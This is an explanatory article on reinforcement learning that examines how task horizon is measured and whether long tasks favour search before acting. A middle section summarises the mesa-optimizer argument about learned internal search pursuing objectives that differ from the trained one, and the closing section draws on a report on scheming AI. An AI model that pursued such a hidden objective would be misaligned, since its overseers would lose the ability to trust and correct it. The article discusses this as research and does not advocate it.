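# Discount factor, episode length and solution depth as definitions of task horizon

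## Searching before acting, and the claim that long tasks require it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Some of these programs look ahead before each decision by simulating several possible futures and acting on the best one, while others act immediately on what they learned in training. Looking ahead takes extra time and computation. Researchers measure the length of a task in at least four ways, and a task can be long by one measure and short by another, which complicates the intuitive claim that looking ahead is more worthwhile for long tasks than for short ones.

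### A maze with five squares

Picture a maze in which the start square opens onto a junction. One passage from the junction leads to a dead end, and the other leads through a corridor square to the exit. The program moving through the maze is the *agent*, the square it occupies is the *state*, and a step to a neighbouring square is an *action*. Stepping onto the exit earns a *reward* of 1 and ends the task; every other step earns 0. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, with each step of delay multiplying a reward's weight by a number γ, here 0.9:

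return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Walking straight to the exit takes three steps, so it yields 0.9² × 1 = 0.81.

A *policy* is a rule, usually a trained network, that gives an action for each state. A *value function* estimates the future return from a state (V) or from taking a particular action in a state (Q). If the agent moves as well as possible, V is 1 at the corridor square, 0.9 at the junction, and 0.81 at both the start and the dead end. At the junction, Q is 0.9 for the corridor and 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for the dead end.

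*A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines the last term, *model*, as access to the workings of the environment that lets an agent query them in any order. An agent without a model has to walk back out if it steps into the dead end, whereas an agent with one can work out where each passage leads before leaving the junction. Programmers can supply the model, as with the rules of chess, or the agent can learn one from experience.

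### Two ways to use a model

Suppose training has left the agent with poor value estimates of 0.6 for the dead end, 0.4 for the corridor square, 0.5 for the junction and 0.3 for the start. A policy trained on these estimates repeatedly walks into the dead end and back out until time runs out, so its return is 0.

*Decision-time search* can rescue this agent without any further training. At the junction, the agent

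1. uses the model to simulate every sequence of two steps;
2. adds up the discounted rewards along each sequence, and scores the square where it ends with the stored value estimate;
3. takes the first step of the best sequence;
4. discards the calculation and starts afresh from the next square.

Taking the corridor and then the exit scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Every other pair of steps ends back at the junction and scores 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405. So the agent enters the corridor, and its return rises to 0.81. A one-step search would have failed, because the dead end (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54) still scores higher than the corridor (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36).

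In large problems, a planner can't simulate every possible sequence of actions. Monte Carlo tree search, used in DeepMind's game-playing agents AlphaZero and MuZero, builds a tree of simulated moves and explores mostly the promising branches. In robotics and other continuous control problems, planners more often sample short action sequences, execute the first action of a good one, and then plan again.

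*Background planning* uses the same model at a different time. During training, the agent picks a state and an action, gets the next state s′ and the reward r from the model, and corrects its stored estimate:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′.

Working back from the exit, the background planner stores 1 for the step from the corridor to the exit, 0.9 for the step from the junction into the corridor, and 0.81 for the step from the start. From then on it looks up the best action. *AMBI* (Gao, Parr and Konidaris, 2026) contrasts background planning, whose computation is spread over many later decisions, with decision-time planning, which concentrates on futures that can follow from the present state but requires computation before the agent acts. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*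 (Alver and Precup, 2022) adds that a decision-time planner usually discards its local value estimates once it has chosen an action. Many systems do both kinds of planning. MuZero, for example, trains its network on the results of its searches and then searches again when it acts.

### Having a model is a different matter from searching

Much of the literature sorts agents into "model-based" and "model-free", which is a different distinction from whether they search before acting. In their survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) call an algorithm model-based if it uses a model, known or learned, and also learns a policy or value function meant to cover all states. AlphaZero and Dyna, the classic background planner, both qualify, although AlphaZero searches before every move and Dyna in its basic form just looks up its action.

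Two recent systems are also hard to label as model-based or model-free. MR.Q learns to predict what happens next, but only because the prediction task gives its network useful internal features. It never simulates a future, and *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026), which uses it as a test case, classes it as model-free. AMBI, built by Gao, Parr and Konidaris, does nearly the reverse. Before each action, it copies its policy and value networks, trains the copies with a model-free algorithm on imagined experience that starts from the current state, and acts with the improved copy.

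| Agent | Model | Simulates futures before acting? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | none | no |
| MR.Q | learned, only to shape the network's features | no |
| Dyna | learned, for use in training | no |
| AlphaZero | given | yes |
| MuZero | learned | yes |
| AMBI | learned | yes, by running a model-free algorithm inside the model |

An agent needs some kind of model to search, but it can have one without searching. So if model-based agents were found to do better on long tasks, that would not establish whether looking ahead when choosing an action contributed.

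### Three comparisons that pass for "the benefit of planning"

The cleanest way to test whether searching before acting helps is to run the same trained agent with and without search. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) did this with MuZero in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* and found a difference of 7.4 percentage points in normalised score. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports gains from adding graph search to trained agents without retraining them, including on long-distance locomotion tasks. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) describes a planner that takes four candidate action sequences from an existing robot policy and simulates each one 12 steps ahead. The planner raised the average success rate across five manipulation tasks by about 15% over the policy alone, and it helped more where the policy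 was weaker.

The difference in such a test is what the term *gain from search* will mean from here on:

gain from search = score with decision-time search − score of the same trained agent with search switched off.

In the five-square maze, the agent with poor estimates has a gain of 0.81 − 0 = 0.81. After background planning has corrected those estimates, the gain is 0.81 − 0.81 = 0, although the maze is the same length. So the gain depends on the quality of the stored policy as well as on the task, which fits the robot result. The gain also excludes anything that search contributed during training. That contribution is large for MuZero, and Hamrick's team concluded that planning was most useful in the learning process. A network with a gain of zero may also have learned to carry out something like a search in its own activations.

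A second kind of comparison is between two learning algorithms, one that searches and one that does not, which also differ in many other ways. On the Gym locomotion benchmark, after a million steps of experience, Chang and colleagues measured a normalised score of 1.46 for MR.Q, which does not search, and 0.41 for TD-MPC2, a leading algorithm that does. Their own algorithm, MRS.Q, uses the same search procedure as TD-MPC2 and scored 1.54, so search alone does not explain TD-MPC2's low score.

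Even adding a planner to an existing algorithm does not always isolate the effect of search. When Chang's team added the planner to MR.Q, its Gym score dropped from 1.46 to 0.67. But the planner also chose the actions during training, which changed the data the agent learned from. The team found that the value function then overestimated returns in nearly every environment. The drop therefore combines damage to learning with any effect of search on individual decisions, and the two scores alone are not enough to separate them.

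Other experiments keep the planner fixed and vary its *budget*, the amount of computation it may spend per decision. Gao and colleagues took one trained checkpoint of a simulated walking humanoid and varied the settings of AMBI's refinement one at a time. Updating the value network more often raised the return most, while lengthening the imagined rollouts had less effect. Varying the budget measures the effect of additional search, which may differ from the effect of the initial search. When Hamrick and colleagues gave MuZero 625 simulations per decision, far more than in training, it scored a median of 4.7 percentage points below the ordinary searching agent, which had beaten no search by 7.4.

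### Where the claim about long tasks comes from

The claim under test is that longer tasks increase the pressure for search at decision time. Its background is an argument about AI safety by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, they asked when training would produce a *mesa-optimizer*, a network that is itself an optimizer because it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They worried that this objective might differ from the one it was trained on. They were thinking mainly of search that a network learns for itself, but they counted the hand-built tree search in Go and chess programs as the same kind of work, done while the program runs rather than during training.

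Their section on tasks begins with tic-tac-toe, which a few simple rules can play perfectly, so training doesn't favour a searcher. They hypothesise that search is attractive in Go, chess and shogi because of the "diverse, branching nature of these environments". A searcher can work out a good action for the current position, whereas training an agent that doesn't search means finding rules of thumb that hold across every position it might meet.

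A toy model makes this precise. An environment has N instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a total of P bits of "optimization power" to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Producing a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) of those bits, and training spreads the remainder evenly over the N instances. The network's own search, by contrast, goes entirely into the instance at hand. Training then favours the x that maximises

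(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If each extra bit of runtime search takes more of the training budget P to produce than the one before, the maximum lies where f′(x) = N, as long as P allows it. Up to that limit, the best x rises with the number of instances N. With P = 100 and f(x) = x², for example, the best x is 1 bit for two instances and 5 bits for ten. At twenty instances it reaches 10 bits, and building the searcher uses the entire training budget.

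The formula has no term for length. A ten-thousand-step routine that is identical every time has N = 1, while a collection of a million one-move puzzles, each with its own trick, has N = 1,000,000. Under this model, the puzzles create the pressure for search, rather than the routine.

Hubinger and colleagues come closest to an argument about task length in their second argument, which concerns compression. Training tends to favour simple policies, and a search procedure can be a short description of complicated behaviour. In their example, if a single maze is "sufficiently long and complicated", a list of every turn is longer than a general method for finding paths through mazes, so training on that maze alone might still produce the general method. Length matters here only if the route is also irregular. At two bits per turn, a route of 1,000 unpredictable turns needs 2,000 bits, whereas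 a straight corridor of 1,000 squares needs little more than "keep going". They then suggest that narrow tasks make mesa-optimizers less likely and that tasks which involve modelling humans make them more likely. They do not list the duration of a task, or the delay before its rewards, among the properties that matter. They do use the phrase "longer time horizons" when discussing network design, to describe the computation a recurrent network can carry out by passing information from one time step to the next.

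Extending their argument from "varied, branching tasks" to "long tasks" therefore needs separate support. Counting action sequences provides it only if more steps also bring more situations that the policy has not learned to handle. With b actions available at each of T steps, there are b^T possible sequences, far too many to memorise, but a policy stores an action for each state, not for each sequence. In the five-square maze, it needs only a handful of entries however long the agent wanders.

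Length can also make search less effective. Chang and colleagues analyse a chain of states in which one of A actions leads forward and the others lead into a trap. A planner that tries m random sequences of n steps finds a worthwhile one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)^m, even if its model and value function are perfect. With ten actions and 1,000 sequences, that probability is about 0.63 for three steps and about one in ten million for ten. An agent that simply followed the value function would move forward at every step. Practical planners let a trained policy suggest actions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Hamrick and colleagues say nearly the opposite of the claim that long tasks require search, remarking that decision-time planning may be insufficient for tasks that demand long-term reasoning, such as sparse-reward tasks and Go.

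Whether the claim holds depends on which of four measures of length is used. The discount factor γ implies a horizon, most often taken to be 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for the maze with γ = 0.9. Episode length, T, is the number of steps until the task ends or time runs out. With a limit of 100 steps, the agent with poor estimates could move back and forth between the dead end and the junction until time ran out, making T = 100. Solution depth, d, is the smallest number of actions that solves the task, here 3. Lookahead depth, k, is the number of steps ahead an agent must search exhaustively to identify the best action, given how it scores the states where the search stops. For the agent with poor estimates, k is 2 at the junction.

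## Horizon as discount factor

The discount factor γ is the easiest of the four measures to find, because nearly every reinforcement learning algorithm has one. A reward n steps away has weight γⁿ, which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero, so no step is the last one that counts. Converting γ into a number of steps therefore requires a convention for where to cut off, and researchers use at least four.

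### Four conversions

The usual figure, 1/(1 − γ), is the sum of all the weights:

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

An agent that collects a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this is 100, the same return as collecting 100 undiscounted rewards of 1 and then stopping. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, give 1/(1 − γ) as a rule of thumb for the number of steps over which an agent optimises its return.

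The *half-life* is the number of steps after which a reward's weight falls to one half. Solving γⁿ = ½ gives n = ln 2/(−ln γ), or about 69 steps for γ = 0.99. The *ε-horizon* replaces one half with a small tolerance ε, giving n = log ε/log γ. With ε = 0.01 and the same γ, a reward has lost 99% of its weight after 459 steps.

The last conversion compares discounting with a plain window of h steps, numbered 0 to h − 1, in which every reward counts equally. The average delay in such a window is (h − 1)/2. Under discounting, the average delay, weighted by γⁿ, is γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 steps for γ = 0.99. Setting the two equal gives the centre-of-mass rule:

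h = 2/(1 − γ) − 1 = 199.

| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Half-life | ε-horizon (ε = 0.01) | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 | 199 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 | 1,999 |

For γ near 1 the columns are almost proportional, so all four conversions put tasks in the same order. A horizon means little unless the reader knows which conversion produced it, because the same γ can give 69 in one paper and 459 in another. The standard figure of 100 for γ = 0.99 is a loose cut-off, since about 37% of the total weight lies beyond the hundredth step.

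### Steps and seconds

Suppose a robot chooses 10 actions per second with γ = 0.99. Its discount horizon of 100 steps lasts 10 seconds. If its engineers raise the control rate to 50 actions per second without changing γ, 100 steps last only two seconds. The robot and its task are the same, but training now gives little weight to rewards that come after the first few seconds.

Keeping the same discounting per second requires a different γ, as Tallec's team explains:

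new γ = γ^(new step length / old step length).

Halving the time step therefore means replacing γ with √γ. If γ = 0.99, the new value is about 0.995, and 1/(1 − γ) rises from 100 steps to about 200 steps, each half as long. The robot at 50 actions per second needs γ ≈ 0.998, which gives 498 steps, or almost exactly the original 10 seconds.

Action repeat has the same effect in the other direction. An agent that holds each action for four video frames, with γ = 0.99 per decision, has a discount horizon of 100 decisions, or 400 frames. To discount by 0.99 per frame, it would need a discount factor of 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961 per decision, which cuts the horizon to about 25 decisions. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) uses the same power rule.

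The natural durations a physical system may have do not determine a number of steps. Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine*, trained controllers for a simplified simulation of a rocket engine. A detonation wave circles the chamber in about 3.7 units of time, and the slow processes behind a change of operating mode take roughly 10 to 100 units. The number of steps in either period depends on how often the controller acts, and the team tried a range of intervals between actions.

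Shorter steps can also make a policy harder to learn for a reason unrelated to foresight. A bad action does little harm when it lasts only an instant, because the agent can correct it at the next step. Tallec and colleagues prove that the gap between Q(s, a) and V(s) shrinks in proportion to the step length, so small errors in a network's estimates are enough to change the ranking of the actions. In their experiments, standard deep Q-learning and a related algorithm for continuous actions failed at small time steps even with γ properly rescaled. A planner might therefore seem to gain an advantage over a learned policy as the number of steps grows, even though the underlying task has not changed.

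### The discount in the goal and the discount in training

In one of its two roles, γ is part of the goal and helps define the task, so changing it can change which action is best. For example, suppose the left branch of a fork gives a reward of 1 immediately and the right branch gives 2 one step later. The left branch is worth 1 and the right branch 2γ, so the right branch is better only when γ is above 0.5. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a fork with the same threshold, and another where the left branch is better for very small and very large γ and the right branch is better for values in between.

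In the five-square maze, by contrast, the best route is the same three steps to the exit for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the discount horizon by ten but doesn't change any of the correct decisions.

Designers can choose γ freely for training, and it need not match the goal's discount factor. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows when the two should differ. The agent in the paper estimates a model from data and then follows the policy that would be optimal if that model were exact. Its *planning loss* is the difference in value between the truly optimal policy and its own, measured in the real environment with the goal's discount factor, at the state where the difference is largest. Training with a lower γ can reduce this loss when the model is estimated, whereas with an exact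 model the only reason to lower γ would be to save computation.

A planner with a high discount factor γ is more likely to overfit when its model is learned from little data. At γ = 0 the agent takes the largest immediate reward, so, barring ties, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the model predicts about the next state. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some possible model, and those that already were remain so. A task with 10 states and 2 actions has 1,024 policies. For γ close enough to 1, at least 256 of them are each optimal under some possible model, unless every state offers the same maximum reward. With that many candidates and little data, the planner is likely to pick a policy that looks good only because of errors in the model.

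Jiang's team turns this into a bound. Let R be the largest possible reward, n the number of samples for each state and action, S and A the numbers of states and actions, and Π the number of policies that can be optimal at the training discount γ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the planning loss is at most

R · [1/(1 − γ_goal) − 1/(1 − γ)] + 2R/(1 − γ)² · √(log(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n).

The first term is the loss from neglecting distant rewards, and the second is the loss from relying on an estimated model. Suppose the goal has a discount factor of 0.99. Training with 0.9 instead raises the first term from 0 to 90R but lowers the factor 1/(1 − γ)² in the second from 10,000 to 100. More data shrinks only the second term, so the best training discount factor rises with the size of the dataset.

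The bound is too loose to pick a γ for a real system, but experiments support its prediction that the best training discount rises with the amount of data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with 10 states and 2 actions, all with a goal discount of 0.99, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short trajectories of data. On average, the best training discount rose with the amount of data but stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. These values correspond to a horizon of two or three steps, compared with 100 for the goal discount. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) evaluated the bound over a wider range of data for another set of random tasks. The bound was tightest at γ = 0 with fewer than 50,000 samples and at the goal's own γ with more than 900,000.

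*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) offers an intuitive reading of the low training discount. Planning with a reduced discount γ_low gives the same policy as keeping the original γ and assuming that, with probability

ε = (γ − γ_low)/γ,

each step lands in a state drawn uniformly at random. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 makes ε about 0.09, so the agent plans as if roughly one step in eleven could take it anywhere. The short horizon is an allowance for errors in the model. A similar benefit is available without any model: *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that for some algorithms that learn values directly from experience, lowering γ is equivalent to a known technique against overfitting in neural networks.

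Jiang's team found the same pattern in decision-time search. They ran UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, on RockSample, a benchmark in which a robot explores a grid for valuable rocks. Although the simulator was accurate and episodes usually lasted hundreds of steps, an intermediate search depth scored best among the depths they tried, which went up to about 20. The best depth increased as the number of simulated trajectories per decision rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 100,000. Since the task stayed the same, the increase came entirely from the added computation.

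The discount factor an agent needs also depends on what it can observe. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) used the *Blackwell discount factor*, the threshold above which raising γ no longer changes the optimal policy. They generated 10,000 random tasks with 10 states each and merged states so that the agent could distinguish only 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1. The threshold tended to fall as the agent saw less. When all states looked alike, γ = 0 was enough, because the agent had no information it could use to adapt its actions to the future.

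They also trained agents on CartPole, a simulation in which a moving cart must balance a pole, with the same limit of 500 steps in every experiment. The agents used PPO, an algorithm that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. With perfect sensors, the largest discount factor they tried, 0.98, did best. With moderate sensor noise, smaller discount factors could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task.

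Unlike the training discount, the Blackwell discount factor is a property of the task and of what the agent can observe, but it does not measure how many steps a plan needs. In the maze, any γ above zero selects the right route, so the threshold is 0. The corresponding discount horizon, 1/(1 − 0), is one step, although the exit is three steps from the start.

### Short-sighted agents on 2,000-step tasks

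Training with a low discount factor is a poor choice when early rewards compete with much larger later ones. Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022) built robot tasks to expose this problem in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*. In PointTSP, a robot has up to 2,000 steps to visit 15 zones, in any order, as quickly as possible. TimedTSP adds a deadline to every zone, and missing one ends the episode. In ColourMatch, visiting a zone changes its colour, and the robot must make six zones match. Each episode has a new random layout, so the robot cannot memorise a route. It earns rewards along the way, so it can learn without special exploration methods.

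The goal in all three tasks is undiscounted (γ = 1), so the formula 1/(1 − γ) gives an infinite horizon even for a task that lasts at most 2,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, a common training value for simulated robots, a reward of 1 that arrives a thousand steps later is worth about 0.00004.

The effect was clearest in TimedTSP. In one layout, two zones were about to expire. Agents trained with γ = 1 went straight to them, while agents trained with γ = 0.99 always went to the nearest zone first, and most soon failed. In PointTSP, the discounted agents reached the first few zones quickly but often left outlying ones until the end, which made the tour slower overall.

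Ordinary PPO learned poorly at γ = 1, so removing the discount was not enough by itself. When up to 2,000 steps remain, the undiscounted return varies enormously from one run to the next, which makes the value function hard to estimate. Li and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict the spread of the return as well as its mean, so that it made smaller updates where the return was uncertain. With this change, the undiscounted agent scored 16.19 on TimedTSP, compared with 14.15 for ordinary PPO at γ = 0.99. A third agent, which first chose a zone and then steered towards it, scored 21.95.

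Those scores are undiscounted. When Li's team scored the same agents with γ = 0.99, ordinary PPO came first with 1.12, ahead of the zone-choosing agent with 0.91 and the undiscounted agent with 0.67. The best agent overall therefore depends on the evaluator's discount. However, discounting does not explain every failure, since the zone-choosing agent beat discounted PPO in ColourMatch under both scoring rules.

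The PointTSP results are some evidence that planning ahead helps. The best agent used a route that a travelling-salesman solver computed at the start of each episode. But it also had a hand-designed map of the problem and a low-level controller trained to follow the route, so its lead is not a gain from search as defined earlier.

The results from Jiang's random tasks and Li's robots are consistent if the training discount is seen as a compromise, high enough to cover the consequences that matter but low enough to keep learning stable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes the same trade-off for agents that adjust an optimisation algorithm's settings while it runs, where a larger γ helped with distant consequences but made learning less stable. The γ in a published experiment may therefore reflect the learning algorithm more than the task.

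The discount factor can also determine whether two agents behave differently. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that optimizes only for reward with one that also optimizes for information about the hidden state. On a diagnosis task and a bandit task, both of which call for several observations before committing to a choice, the two planners behaved identically at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking planner's success rate was higher by 7 percentage points on the diagnosis task and 22 on the bandit task.

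### A horizon of 256 for labelling digits

An experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, most clearly separates γ from the need for foresight. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) turned MNIST into a reinforcement learning task to study how a task's horizon affects the amount of training it requires. At each step, the agent labels a randomly drawn image and immediately receives a reward of 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The label does not affect which image comes next, and there are no episodes.

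Hilton's team then varied the "horizon" h from 1 to 256 by changing only the discount in the training algorithm, through the centre-of-mass rule:

γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1).

At h = 1, γ is 0. At h = 256, γ is about 0.992. The algorithm was a variant of PPO, set to credit each label with the discounted sum of all the rewards that followed it, minus the value function's prediction:

credit = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … − V.

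Only r₀ has anything to do with the label. The later rewards depend on other images and other labels. The value function can learn their average and subtract it, but their random variation remains. Since the steps are independent, the variances add up, and the later rewards contribute noise equal to

γ² + γ⁴ + … = γ²/(1 − γ²) = ¼(h + 1/h − 2)

times the variance of a single reward. This is zero at h = 1 and about 63.5 at h = 256.

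The noise carries over to the policy gradient, the direction in which the algorithm adjusts the network. Hilton's team gives a proof sketch that its covariance is approximately

Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2),

where the matrices Σ and Π depend on the network but not on h. (This Π is unrelated to the count of policies above.) Σ is the noise inherent in learning to read digits from samples, while the Π term comes from crediting labels with rewards they did not cause. Once h is more than a few steps, 1/h is negligible and the noise grows along a straight line that starts above zero. Averaging over c times as many samples cancels a c-fold increase in variance. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy should therefore follow a straight line too:

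samples ≈ a + b·h.

To test the prediction, the team trained networks with 1/64 to 8 times the default number of parameters and counted the steps until they labelled 99% of the images correctly. The counts followed straight lines closely, though less well for large networks and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, the counts fell slightly as h rose, and the team suspected a problem with the training settings.

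Looking past the current image would have been useless in the experiment. No label affects which images come next, so a perfect simulation of the next 256 steps would add the same expected future reward to each of the ten options. The best label is also the same at every γ. As h grew, it became harder to work out which label had produced which reward.

This could mislead a comparison between a searching agent and a policy. With a fixed sample budget, a network trained at h = 256 would tend to make more mistakes than one trained at h = 1. A simulator that revealed the reward for each label would let a one-step search correct those mistakes. The gain from search could then rise with h, and a graph would seem to show that longer horizons require planning, even though one step of search would be enough at every h.

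Hilton and colleagues speculate that a task's true horizon depends on how long rewards are delayed after the actions that the agent is currently learning, and that γ sets only an upper bound on it.

### How deep to search without a value function

The best case for γ as a measure of search comes from planners that have a simulator but no value function. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, analyse a simple one. From the current state, the planner

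1. tries each of the b available actions C times in the simulator, since an action may have random outcomes;
2. does the same from every resulting state, down to a depth of H steps;
3. gives the states at the bottom a value of zero;
4. works back up the tree, averaging over the outcomes of each action and keeping the best action at each state;
5. takes the best action at the top.

The amount of computation required is on the order of (bC)^H. This does not depend on the number of states, so the method is usable in principle even when that number is enormous or infinite, but the computation grows exponentially with H.

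The discount factor determines H. If no reward exceeds R, all the rewards after step H are together worth at most γ^H · R/(1 − γ). To keep that below ε, the planner needs

H = log(ε(1 − γ)/R) / log γ.

With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this gives 917 steps. This is twice the 459 in the table because individually negligible rewards can add up to a significant total. Guaranteeing that the resulting policy is within ε of optimal requires an even greater depth, because small errors accumulate over many decisions. The formula in the paper's main theorem gives 1,971 steps.

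A better algorithm can't remove the exponential growth in general. Kearns et al. prove this with a tree in which every state offers two actions and one randomly chosen leaf holds a reward, with nothing along the way to indicate where it is. Any planner that has only a simulator and must be near-optimal on every task needs on the order of 2^H simulator calls, where H is now the simple ε-horizon log ε/log γ. With ε = 0.01, that is about 18 trillion calls for γ = 0.9 and about 10¹³⁸ for γ = 0.99.

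γ therefore sets an upper bound on how deep such a planner has to search, but a task may need much less depth. In the maze with γ = 0.99, the formula gives a depth of 917, although three steps are enough to find the exit from the start. In the digit task at h = 256, it gives more than 1,200, although the planner needs to check only the current image. The search can also take much less computation than in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues point out that a planner can merge duplicate states at the same level of the tree, so that no level has more entries than there are reachable states. For the maze, that means at most five squares per level and fewer than 5,000 entries across all 917 levels.

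A value function further weakens the link between γ and depth. If the planner uses value estimates instead of zero for the states where its search ends, it no longer has to search until the remaining rewards are negligible. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) derives a performance bound for this kind of search. Compared with looking one step ahead, looking H steps ahead multiplies the influence of value-function errors by at most γ^(H−1), but adds error from the model. For ten steps, that factor is 0.39 at γ = 0.9 and 0.91 at γ = 0.99, so when γ is high, the bound guarantees little reduction in the influence of value errors from a short search. How much reduction the agent needs depends on how inaccurate its value estimates are. With exact values and an exact model, one step of lookahead finds the best action at any γ.

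## Horizon as episode length

Episode length, T, looks easier to interpret than a discount factor, since anyone can count steps. But the term can refer to four different things:

- the *time limit*, the number of steps after which the experimenter stops the attempt;
- the *natural end*, an event within the task that finishes it, such as checkmate or a fall;
- the *realized length*, the number of steps an agent actually took;
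- the *required length*, the number of steps the task demands.

In the five-square maze, the realized length is 100 for the agent that wanders until the 100-step limit and 3 for a competent agent, but the required length is 3 for both.

### Time limits and natural ends

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, defines an episode as a complete attempt that ends in success, failure or time-out. A learning algorithm has to treat time-outs differently from real endings. A simulated robot that falls over can get no more reward. But experimenters also reset the simulator while the robot is still walking, to give it more varied experience, and that robot could have gone on getting reward.

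Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show how value estimates go wrong when an algorithm ignores this difference. After a step that earns r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate towards a target:

- r + γV(s′) if the episode continues;
- r if the episode ends, since no reward can follow.

If the algorithm treats a time-out as termination, the same transition has the target r + γV(s′) early in an episode and r on the last step. An agent that can't observe how much time remains learns an average of the two.

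Pardo's team demonstrated the problem on a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Every move cost 1, γ was 0.99, and episodes stopped after three steps. For squares not next to a goal, one step in three was the last of its episode, so the estimates settled at

V = −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × V(best neighbouring square).

A square next to the larger goal has a value of 49. This formula gives values of 31.3, 19.7 and 12.0 for squares two, three and four steps away. Without a time limit, the correct values would be 47.5, 46.0 and 44.6. Stepping onto the smaller goal yields 19, so an agent next to it ignores the larger goal if that goal is more than three steps away. With unlimited time, the agent should be willing to walk up to 23 steps to reach the larger goal.

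The remedy depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If the limit is only a training convenience, the algorithm should keep γV(s′) in the target at a time-out and drop it only when the episode ends naturally. With this change, a simulated one-legged robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. If the limit is part of the task, the agent needs the remaining time as an input. When the same robot received this input in 300-step episodes, it learned to dive forward just before the end to gain distance. Both agents used PPO, so they acted without searching ahead, even in the million-step run.

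A smaller task from the same paper shows how little foresight a long episode can require. The agent can wait, which gives no reward, or jump, which gives a reward of 1, followed by −1 at every later step. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. For an agent that observes the time remaining, the same simple rule works whether T is 10 or 10,000.

Mishandled time-outs could also distort a test of how useful search is. They make the value estimates less accurate, and search can compensate for inaccurate estimates, as it did in the maze. Time-outs make up a larger share of the data when episodes are short, so this error alone could make search look more useful on *shorter* episodes.

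Language-model developers face a related problem when they cap the length of answers during training. *DAPO* (2025) reports that penalising every cut-off answer adds noise, because sound reasoning can lose reward for being long. Leaving these answers out of the updates can help, but in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) the benefit shrank as the limit rose from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens (pieces of text), and at 32,000 the model did better without the exclusion. In *EasyPPO* (2026), ignoring cut-off answers when updating both the policy and the value function left the model with no direct incentive to finish. Rewards among finished answers rose, but almost all answers eventually hit the limit.

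Ending an episode at success or failure causes a different problem, because the ending reveals something about the reward. Such endings do speed up learning, according to the documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and human feedback, because the agent spends no time in situations where its actions no longer matter. But CartPole ends when the pole falls, so an agent with a positive reward per step just has to make episodes last. MountainCar ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so a negative reward per step is enough to make the agent finish quickly.

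An algorithm that has to infer the reward can therefore solve either task by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. Some algorithms have a built-in bias towards one sign. GAIL, which learns to imitate an expert, reached a third of the expert's performance in one test without seeing any demonstrations. The library's developers recommend fixed-length episodes for such tests, because otherwise one algorithm can beat another just by having the right bias.

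### The span over which training rewards consequences

An episode can end before or after the point at which training stops rewarding consequences. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith uses *intuitive episode* for any natural-seeming unit of time, such as a game of chess or a conversation with one user. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences.

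In one of Carlsmith's examples, an agent chooses each day between taking a reward of 1 and giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The designers call each day an episode. If training rewards only same-day consequences, the agent should learn to take the 1. Carlsmith cites experiments from 2020 in which simple policy-gradient agents learned this, but Q-learning agents with suitable settings sometimes learned to give the reward away almost 90% of the time. The incentivized episode therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as on where the designers divide time.

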